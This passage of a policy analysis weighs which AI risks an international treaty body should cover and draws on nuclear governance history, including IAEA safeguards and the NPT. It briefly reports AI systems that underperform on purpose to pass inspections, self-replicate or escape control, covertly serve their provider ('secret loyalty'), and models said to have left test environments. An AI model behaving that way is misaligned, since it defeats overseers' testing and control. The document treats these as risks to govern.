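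The Global Call followed in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation helped launch a list of four extreme risks by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and later republished it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and set out the dangers they are meant to reduce.

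| Issue | IDAIS | Global Call | ICT4Peace Foundation | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation or mass persuasion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear command | No | Yes | Yes, under cyber | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | No | No |
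| Mass surveillance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to children | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bias | No | No | No | Yes, as a malfunction |
| Job loss | No | In the appeal, but not among its examples | No | Excluded |
| People using AI to seize power | No | No | No | No |

The agreement on the top three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Yoshua Bengio took part in the Beijing meeting and signed the Global Call. The campaign reports that six domains (the top three rows plus autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety) "surfaced independently" in all its workshops, including the London session. But it convened those workshops itself, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably already share some views about them. The London participants also raised AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

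People who agree on the gravest dangers may still want a wider agenda. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, both signed the Global Call. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has already governed. Robinson also belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders whose declaration on AI calls for urgent action on discrimination and mass surveillance as well as on weapons.

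The list could be much shorter. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* proposes a single prohibition, on developing AI vastly more capable than humans.

Scholefield and colleagues found that most treaty proposals would regulate any model whose training takes more than a certain amount of compute, rather than starting from a list of harms. The thresholds they cite range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At the July launch, the Strategic Foresight Group's president suggested 10^26 to 10^27, up to a million times the lowest of those figures. A compute threshold only postpones the choice of issues, because auditors who examine a model above it still need to know what to look for. Two of the proposals call for tests of dangerous capabilities, which could include cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring weapons and developing AI.

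### Applying the tests

In the table below, "partly" means that the verdict holds for some cases, and "contested" means that informed people dispute it.

| Issue | Severity | Borders | Competition | Shared interest | Definition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Contested: one kills few people, but many could escalate a war | Partly: the main danger is to states at war | Yes: armies fear being slower | Contested: major armies want them | Contested: human approval may be a rubber stamp | No: UN arms talks cover them |
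| Nuclear command | Yes: nobody can recall a missile | Yes: fallout and retaliation spread | Partly: faster decisions may look like an advantage | Yes: the US and China agreed in 2024 | Partly: the rule is short, but the systems are secret | Yes: no body checks it |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Yes: a virus can spread worldwide | Yes: models and pathogens both travel | Contested: all states fear terrorists, but safeguards cost companies money | Yes: terrorists threaten every state | Partly: tests exist, but their results are hard to interpret | Partly: treaties ban the weapons but have no rules for models |
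| Cyberattack | Contested: victims can repair most damage, but a long blackout kills | Yes: attackers work from abroad | Yes: spy agencies want the capability | Contested: states object less to their own attacks | Contested: defenders need the same skills | Partly: cybercrime treaties have no rules for models |
| Automated AI research | Contested: it depends on how fast gains compound | Yes: the resulting system could affect everyone | Yes: a state that slows down may lose its lead | Contested: states fear losing control, but also losing the race | Contested: it has begun and has no natural dividing line | Yes: no body limits it |
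| Systems that replicate or escape control | Contested: experts dispute how likely this is | Yes: copies can run on servers anywhere | Partly: nobody wants an escape, but precautions take time | Yes: an escaped system serves no state | Partly: testers can look for copying, but may miss hidden aims | Yes: national institutes run tests, but no body sets rules |
| Seizure of power | Yes: the losers may never regain control | Contested: it may stay domestic, except in a leading power | Contested: leaders may say rivals force them to centralise | No: some rulers would gain | No: states disagree about legitimate rule | Yes: no body has this task |
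| Mass surveillance | Contested: it harms many people and can entrench a regime | Partly: companies export the tools | No: a state can stop alone | No: many governments use it | Partly: social scoring is easier to define than excessive policing | Partly: human rights bodies can criticise it |
| Disinformation | Contested: its effect on beliefs is hard to measure | Yes: campaigns reach other countries | Partly: strict platforms may lose users | No: governments disagree about what is false | No: manipulation shades into persuasion | Partly: some national laws apply |
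| Bias | Contested: courts can correct many errors, but not all | No: a state can ban a biased system | No: few states gain an edge from bias | No: states define equality differently | Partly: auditors can measure some kinds | No: national regulators and courts deal with it |
| Job loss | Contested: forecasts differ widely | Partly: companies can move work abroad | Contested: a tax on automation may drive firms away | No: states disagree about protecting jobs | No: AI is one cause among several | No: governments and the International Labour Organization deal with it |

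The tests have different uses, so an issue should not be judged by how many it passes. If an issue clearly fails the severity or cross-border test, national governments can keep it. If it fails the shared-interest test, a treaty is unlikely for now, however serious the danger. The mandate can still include an issue that is hard to define, but with weaker powers, such as requiring incident reports, until drafters can write a better rule.

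On this reading, the strongest candidates are the use of AI in nuclear command and AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Automated AI research is a less certain candidate, because people dispute how severe the harm would be, whether the powers share an interest in governing it, and how to define it. It still belongs on the list because the possible harm is extreme and no state can remove the risk alone.

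Systems that replicate or escape control should also be on the list. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) argues that if a rogue AI threatened humanity's existence, it would not matter which state or company built it first, so every state would gain from preventing it. Most military technology, by contrast, at least helps its owner. Testing is the weak point, because systems that deliberately underperform might pass an inspection they should fail. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, early research has found such systems, as well as systems that can do parts of self-replication. The treaty would also have to state what a single approval covers, because the IDAIS rule permits copying with "explicit human approval and assistance", and a company might approve thousands of copies with one click.

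A narrow rule on cyberattacks seems better than a general one. IDAIS would prohibit AI systems that can carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously. The Global Call gives the example of an uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both leave ordinary hacking to the police. Governments may still resist because they value the capability. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. A state that treats such models as national assets may be slow to let an international body examine them.

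Autonomous weapons easily pass the competition test, but they already have a forum, a UN expert group whose work states had extended until 2026. Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that in 2024 China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a treaty or were undecided. These states would have the same objections in a new organisation, so a drafter has little reason to move the subject there unless the existing talks collapse.

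The remaining issues, including mass surveillance, are better left out of the mandate. UNESCO has a voluntary recommendation against mass surveillance, but that agreement would probably not survive an attempt to add inspectors. One-party states are not alone in wanting to avoid restrictions. The Global Call's organisers note that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

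The case for including disinformation is stronger, and three of the four lists mention it in some form. But a body that policed it would have to judge political speech, on which its members disagree. The Global Call suggests a narrower rule against manipulating large populations with systems that are more persuasive than human experts. Researchers can measure how persuasive a system is, so that part of the rule might become workable. The body would still have to decide which political campaigns counted as manipulation.

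A biased AI system can ruin someone's life if it leads to them being wrongly imprisoned or refused asylum. The Elders are right to call discrimination urgent, but each government can act on it without waiting for the others. Small states may need help dealing with foreign companies that ignore their regulators, but they could get it through technical assistance or by coordinating with other regulators.

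Job loss could eventually affect more people than any cyberattack. The Global Call warns of mass unemployment, yet none of its example red lines concerns jobs. Scholefield and colleagues leave out the labour market, along with the environment and global inequality, because the treaty proposals do not directly apply to these issues. An inspector can check whether a company tested a model, but governments deal with unemployment through taxes, benefits and training, and they will not give an AI inspectorate authority over those.

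### When the tests conflict

The easiest agreement to reach may also be the least important. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want a computer to be able to launch nuclear missiles, so they would give up little by promising not to allow it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. All of this could happen even if a human made the final decision, so a ban on automated launch would address only a small part of the danger.

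The Strategic Foresight Group's list goes further and includes AI in early-warning and decision-support systems. A rule on these systems would matter more, but armies keep them secret and may believe that AI makes them more reliable. The Global Call presents red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states and describes this as an advantage. It does help to get signatures, but the limits that all states will accept can be very weak. A ban on automated launch is still worth having, provided that governments do not then claim to have solved the problem of AI and nuclear war.

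The danger from automated AI research may be very large, but it is hard to define. The London experts observed that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems and that this improvement is continuous, so any limit will look arbitrary. Arbitrary limits often work, and drivers accept a speed limit of 50 because they care little whether it is 50 or 52. But a limit on AI research might stop one state's leading project and spare its rival's, so each state would argue for the figure that suited it.

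Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion column, argues that defining AI risk has become a matter of international competition, whereas the blast and radiation from a nuclear weapon are the same no matter who describes them. This seems a little too pessimistic, since The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution. The companies have no common benchmark, but their thresholds at least give drafters definitions to compare.

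A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent such a system from existing, so the treaty would have to restrict the research that leads to it. Its drafters would still have to decide which research that is.

Competition can also make agreement harder. When a state could gain more by breaking a rule, its rivals have a greater need for a treaty, but that state has less reason to sign one. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* says the Global Call is unlikely to change concrete governance, largely because of American opposition. Some proposals try to avoid this problem by asking less of states. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a package for the two countries: red lines for nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous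 AI. Neither country would have to slow its AI development, which makes agreement more likely but does not limit their competition to develop AI.

The gap test can mislead when an existing body nominally covers an issue but can't act on it. Several of the London experts wanted to extend the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI through court rulings, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. That would also avoid years of negotiation. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so even if a court ruled that its ban extends to AI, there would be nobody to test the models. A drafter should ask whether the existing body has the staff and the legal power to act on AI.

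### The hard case of concentrated power

People who try to seize power, or to keep it without consent, have always needed soldiers to fire, police to make arrests and officials to keep the files. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that did this work would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. A president, general or company head who controlled such systems might need very few accomplices, and could use surveillance to find opponents before they organised. The people who lost power might have no way to win it back.

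Nobody knows how close AI systems are to doing all this, but in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Yet none of the four lists contains a rule against people using AI to seize power. The IDAIS red line on "power seeking" concerns AI systems that increase their own influence, so it would not clearly apply to a general who ordered an obedient system to help him take the capital.

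Such a rule would restrain some of the governments that would have to sign it. To enforce it, an international body would have to judge whether a member's rulers held power legitimately, and few governments of any kind would accept that. Some would refuse because they intended to use AI against their opponents, and others because they feared that a rival might use inspections to weaken them.

Governments also fear losing power, and a drafter can use that fear to win their support for a rule. A president has good reason to worry that the company supplying the army's AI has put hidden instructions in it. The London experts discussed this as "secret loyalty", where an AI system covertly serves its provider or deployer instead of its users. Most governments could support a ban on secret loyalties in the systems they buy. Testers could check for them, though they might miss a well-hidden one.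 The ban would protect whoever was in office, elected or not, and it would not stop a dictator from openly ordering his AI systems to suppress a protest.

A narrow mandate could therefore cover secret loyalties and require members to disclose their largest AI projects, which would make it harder for a small group to build one unnoticed. It would have to leave the rest to constitutions, courts and human rights law. This is unsatisfactory, because the governments most likely to misuse AI are often those whose courts are least able to stop them. But a general ban on seizing power would probably drive away states that must take part for the other rules to work.

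The drafter can at least check that the other rules do not make a seizure of power easier. If the treaty let only a few licensed projects build frontier AI, anyone who captured one of them would have very few rivals.

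## How nuclear governance drew its boundary

A drafter who has chosen an issue still has to state which activities fall under it. American officials faced this problem with atomic energy in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee to plan its international control. The committee's plan, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), appeared in March. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, and David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the technical consultants.

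### Dangerous work and safe work

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. A state that wants a bomb can enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235. Or it can run a reactor, which turns some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically. Nuclear power stations need much of the same equipment, so banning all of it would also have ended hopes of cheap atomic electricity.

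The consultants rejected the idea of leaving atomic energy work to nations and sending inspectors, because they expected it to breed suspicion and deceit. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that trying to outlaw atomic energy with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would exhaust people without making them safe.

They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run the dangerous work in every country. But they thought a monopoly over all atomic work would be "hard to live under" and would lose public support, so they needed a dividing line. Under the definition in a later chapter on Atomic Archive, an activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three problems of making a bomb, or could do so after "subtle alterations". The problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of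 the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. An activity was safe if it could not contribute to a bomb even when the people running it wanted it to. For the technology of 1946 this gave two lists:

- **Dangerous:** mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.
- **Safe:** radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, less clearly, large power reactors, provided that the reactors used "denatured" fuel.

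A uranium mine harms nobody beyond its own district, and it is on the first list only because every bomb requires uranium. The consultants were looking for steps every bomb-maker has to take, and controlling any one of them would in principle have been enough to prevent bombs from being made.

Denaturing meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not remove the additive. The consultants estimated that a state which seized the fuel of a denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. Much of the safe list depended on denaturing. Even with it, each kilowatt from a safe power reactor would have required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so the Authority would have run about half of the world's atomic power.

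Newspapers made so much of denaturing that the government asked twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, to explain its limits. In their statement of 9 April, included in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plant. Some denatured material would still explode, though much less powerfully. They concluded that denaturing was helpful but could not provide adequate safety on its own.

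Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are harsher. Their study of what this period can teach people who want to govern AI, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describes denaturing as technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium, because a skilled designer can make a bomb from almost any mixture of its isotopes, but it seems too strong for uranium. Today's inspectors still distinguish uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235, which nobody can use directly in a practical bomb, from uranium with more. An enrichment plant can turn the first kind into the second, however, so the first kind is safe only while its owner has no access to such a plant. Modern plants are much smaller and easier to hide than those of 1946.

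The consultants wrote that the line "will not stay fixed", and that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line.

### Baruch's version and how it failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan at the UN. His speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the division between dangerous and safe work. The Authority would own or manage the dangerous work and license the rest. Baruch also described an advantage that drafters of an AI mandate might want to borrow. Because only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would be an "unambiguous danger signal". An inspector who found one would not have to prove its owners' intentions.

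Zaidi and Dafoe describe what Baruch changed. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to protect one. He also shifted mining and refining from the Authority towards private industry, although his speech is vaguer on this point, proposing to put uranium under the Authority's "dominion" in ways that varied with local conditions. Finally, he wanted the Authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium, which would have forced the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States had given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have walked away halfway through and lost little.

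The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood to mean that the plan had failed.

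Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. The two governments distrusted each other and had clashing interests in much of the world. By mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

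Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from this episode, some of them encouraging. A frightening technology and a sense of crisis can turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy. Even people who care mainly about national power may back it, although their support can be cynical and brief. Other lessons are gloomier. Secrecy distorts the debate, and governments mostly get by without a clear plan. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

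In 1946 the two sides fought mostly over who would disclose first, who would disarm first, and whether a great power could veto its own punishment, and very little over which activities were dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was war. A treaty on AI could define its subject very well and still fail in the same way. If it began with a full inventory of every country's data centres, and the leading state gave up nothing until a later stage, that state's rivals would have the same reasons to refuse that Stalin had.

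### What the IAEA covers

President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, offering countries access to nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of this offer, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957. The Agency's two main tasks are to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to apply safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. It owns no mines or bomb-material plants.

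Under the 1957 Statute alone, the safeguards apply only to materials, equipment and information that the Agency has supplied or arranged, or where states ask for them. A country that built its own reactor and fuelled it with its own uranium could lawfully keep the inspectors out.

The Statute also defines its subject by listing materials, whereas the 1946 plan listed activities. "Special fissionable material" means plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and anything that contains them. The Agency's Board of Governors can add other fissionable materials to the list, so states do not have to renegotiate the treaty when physicists find another one that could be used in a bomb.

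The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made safeguards compulsory for most of its members. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, it came out of a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both expected a wave of new nuclear states and began serious negotiations in 1965. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

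The wording of the prohibition also changed. The Statute is meant to prevent any "military purpose", while the NPT forbids nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The NPT's wording is narrower in that it permits military reactors, but wider in that it covers explosive devices described as peaceful. India, which never joined the NPT, called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. NPT members cannot use that excuse, because the treaty covers any nuclear explosive device regardless of its stated purpose.

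Each member without nuclear weapons then signs its own safeguards agreement with the Agency, based on a model that the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. (INFCIRC is short for "information circular".) The model gives inspectors the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons or other explosive devices. They are not there to judge whether a reactor is safe, whether a country needs it or what its army is doing next door. The system works roughly as follows:

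1. The state sets up its own system for accounting for nuclear material, and declares its stocks and the design of its plants.
2. The Agency and the state agree on "strategic points" in each plant where inspectors can measure what flows through.
3. Inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
4. If the numbers do not add up, the Agency asks for an explanation. It can request a special inspection if the answers are not good enough.

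The model also protects the inspected state. Inspectors must avoid hampering its industry and must guard its commercial secrets, and the state can object to a particular inspector. Full accounting begins only once uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so it does not cover mines. A country may own an enrichment plant as long as it declares it. In 1946 the consultants had wanted to take both mines and enrichment plants out of national control.

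*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons about AI, and stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anybody. Inspectors' findings go to the agency's Board, where 13 of the 35 seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology and member states elect the other 22 members. If the Board thinks a country has broken its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

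### Counting to eight kilograms

No factory can account for every gram, so the Agency had to decide how much missing material would matter. It calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly enough that somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also set goals for how quickly it should notice a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

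| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These figures are conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a competent designer could build a bomb with less. Inspectors can still use the figures because they can measure plutonium by the same standard in every country.

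Suppose that a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It begins the year with 400 kg and receives another 1,200 kg. It ships 1,150 kg as finished fuel and discards 4 kg as measured waste. At the end of the year it should have:

400 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 4 = 446 kg

Inspectors check the stock and find 437 kg. The 9 kg shortfall, which the Agency calls "material unaccounted for", is more than one significant quantity.

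A bomb's worth of plutonium can appear to be missing without any theft, because some of it sticks to pipes and every instrument is slightly wrong. Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the plutonium received, or 6 kg. The shortfall is one and a half standard deviations, and a plant with no theft would show one at least that large about one year in fifteen. If inspectors raised the alarm only at three standard deviations, or 18 kg, this shortfall would not trigger it. If they raised it at 8 kg, they would raise a false alarm at a plant with no theft about one year in eleven, and would still miss half of the cases in which someone had taken 8 kg.

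Inspectors can do better by closing the accounts every month. The plant receives about 100 kg a month, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 kg, ignoring errors in the stock counts, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. A thief who took 0.7 kg a month would be harder to catch, although inspectors might notice the trend by adding up the months. This is why the seals and cameras matter. Even with a precise threshold for a scarce metal that they can weigh, inspectors may still be unable to tell whether someone has taken that much.

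### What the accounts missed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to let them inspect any site. They found that Iraq had spent much of the 1980s on a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly by electromagnetic separation. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting.

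The accounting had not detected any of this, because it could only reveal material missing from a declared stock. Iraq's secret programme mostly used undeclared uranium and buildings, so its accounts could balance while it worked on a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a rushed plan to take highly enriched fuel from its declared reactors, but the war cut the plan short.

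The legal text was only part of the problem. INFCIRC/153 already required the Agency to ensure that safeguards covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, and allowed it to ask for special inspections. But in practice the Agency had kept to the places that states declared, partly because its members preferred this. An institution can therefore cover less than its mandate allows.

The Board approved the remedy, a model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more to the Agency, including its uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enrichment. The subject is still nuclear material and its diversion, but inspectors may see more in order to verify it. The drafter of an AI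 mandate could likewise widen inspectors' access without adding a new issue.

The Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, have long declined. The Protocol also came too late to expose Iran's secret nuclear work, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group revealed the work in 2002. Under its old arrangements with the Agency, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could argue that the declaration was not yet due. The Agency found that Iran had broken other obligations. For an AI treaty, the equivalent question is whether a developer must report a project when it plans it, when it starts training or when the model is finished.

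### The bargain and the submarine exemption

The NPT rewards countries without nuclear weapons for accepting these inspections by recognising their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committing members to share the technology. The IAEA helps them with cancer treatment, crop research and power stations. This is a familiar case of issue linkage, which Wasil and colleagues also found in the chemical weapons treaty.

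The bargain lets countries come very close to a bomb without breaking the NPT. A member may enrich uranium for power stations, build up a stock and train its engineers. It can then withdraw from the treaty at three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The consultants of 1946 had feared this sort of outcome when they warned against letting nations own the dangerous plants.

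The NPT exempts naval fuel because it prohibits nuclear explosives, not all military uses of nuclear material, so a member may run a submarine on nuclear power. Navies don't want inspectors in their submarines, so INFCIRC/153 lets a state take material out of safeguards for this use if it makes an arrangement with the Agency and promises not to put the material in a weapon. American and British submarines use highly enriched uranium, the material that inspectors worry about most. No country without nuclear weapons had used the exemption when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil has been working on a nuclear-powered submarine for decades.

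An exemption for "national security uses" would be a much bigger loophole in an AI treaty than the exemption for submarine reactors is in nuclear governance. A submarine reactor is a recognisable object with a fixed amount of fuel, whereas a military data centre could run the same models as a civilian one. A government could put its entire leading AI project beyond inspection by moving it into a military data centre.

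### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who want to govern AI often turn to nuclear history. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons from it. Outside academia, Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* asks why a technology that its makers compare to nuclear weapons is almost entirely unregulated, when civilian nuclear work is subject to elaborate international controls.

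AI and nuclear technology have similar inputs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares the advanced chips that train AI models to the plants that enrich uranium, because both are physical equipment that few possess. A body could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel. But a chip is like the plant, not the plutonium, because it is a machine for making the dangerous thing.

The dangerous thing in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If someone steals 9 kg of plutonium, the accounts can reveal that 9 kg is missing. Weights are stored in a computer file, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place. The opening stock, closing stock and shipments would still agree, although the thief had a complete working copy. If a company publishes the weights, nobody can retrieve all the copies.

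Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable over time, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, is about the same as in 1990, because the physics has not changed. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^23 five years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it. The nuclear equivalent would be a significant quantity of plutonium that shrank from 8 kg to 250 g in five years.

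AI also lacks a clear border between civil and military work, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out. Nuclear inspectors can draw one because reactors and bombs are different objects, and most steps from one to the other leave physical traces. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. It argues that nuclear comparisons raise false hopes of controlling the spread of models, and put too much emphasis on weapons and too little on economic uses. This objection seems right about a treaty covering all of AI, but it has less force against a rule on a single use that directly concerns weapons, such as AI in nuclear command.

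In September 2026 an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, made a broader case against treating nuclear governance as a template. The essay accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its power, its dual uses and the race it has set off. However, governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI, faster than states can regulate it. AI has also caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission, which alarmed Washington. The essay argues that such incidents are unlikely to create lasting political pressure because they have not yet done large-scale damage. *Norocul se poate epuiza*, Digi24's Romanian summary, adds that people can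 copy, transfer and adapt models in ways that are impossible with nuclear material.

War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* finds one useful parallel between nuclear weapons and AI in the power individuals hold over them. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model. But a missile does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear treaties have no rule for that situation because no state has offered a working bomb to the public.

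*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Nuclear safeguards partly support this conclusion. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run its own accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results. An AI inspectorate would have little to check in a country whose government did not know what its companies were training.

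### Did the treaty hold back the bomb?

This history matters less if nuclear governance achieved little. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but today nine have them. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" tend to credit the NPT and its inspectors for the smaller number.

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* credits American power, rather than treaties, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that most American allies did not build them because they believed the United States would defend them, while Israel did when American support was uncertain. Treaties did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, and South Korea and Japan are now discussing nuclear weapons because they doubt American protection. The article counts four new nuclear states since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, although Israel probably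 had a bomb before then.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives similar examples. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States offered them protection and trade and threatened to withdraw military support. Libya gave in after long pressure from the United States and Britain. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. That is doubtful for Iraq, because most of the secret enrichment effort that inspectors uncovered in 1991 came after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

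Herzog (2025) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an excerpt from an article he wrote with David Allison. He argues that a robust non-proliferation regime has contained the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states. Alliances cannot be the whole explanation, because some countries outside them also gave up their weapons or programmes. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, neutral Sweden and Switzerland dropped their programmes because of the cost. South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid was ending. These cases show that countries had several reasons to stop. They do not show that the treaty was decisive, but it may have made stopping easier by letting each country check that its neighbours had stopped too.

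The two explanations also overlap. When Washington puts pressure on an ally or a rival, it needs to know what that country is doing, and other governments are more likely to help if the evidence comes from an international inspectorate rather than from US intelligence, which they may not believe. Inspectors can only write reports, so they depend on powerful states to act on what they find. In Iran's case, sanctions followed the IAEA's findings. Since alliances, superpower pressure and the treaty all operated during the same decades, nobody can say with much confidence how many nuclear states there would be without the NPT.

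For an AI rule, the objection is most serious where the rule would bind the strongest states. The United States and the Soviet Union enforced non-proliferation on others while keeping their own arsenals, as the NPT allowed. A limit on AI systems that improve AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, because they have most of the leading projects. Neither relies on another state's security guarantee that could be withdrawn, and each could veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

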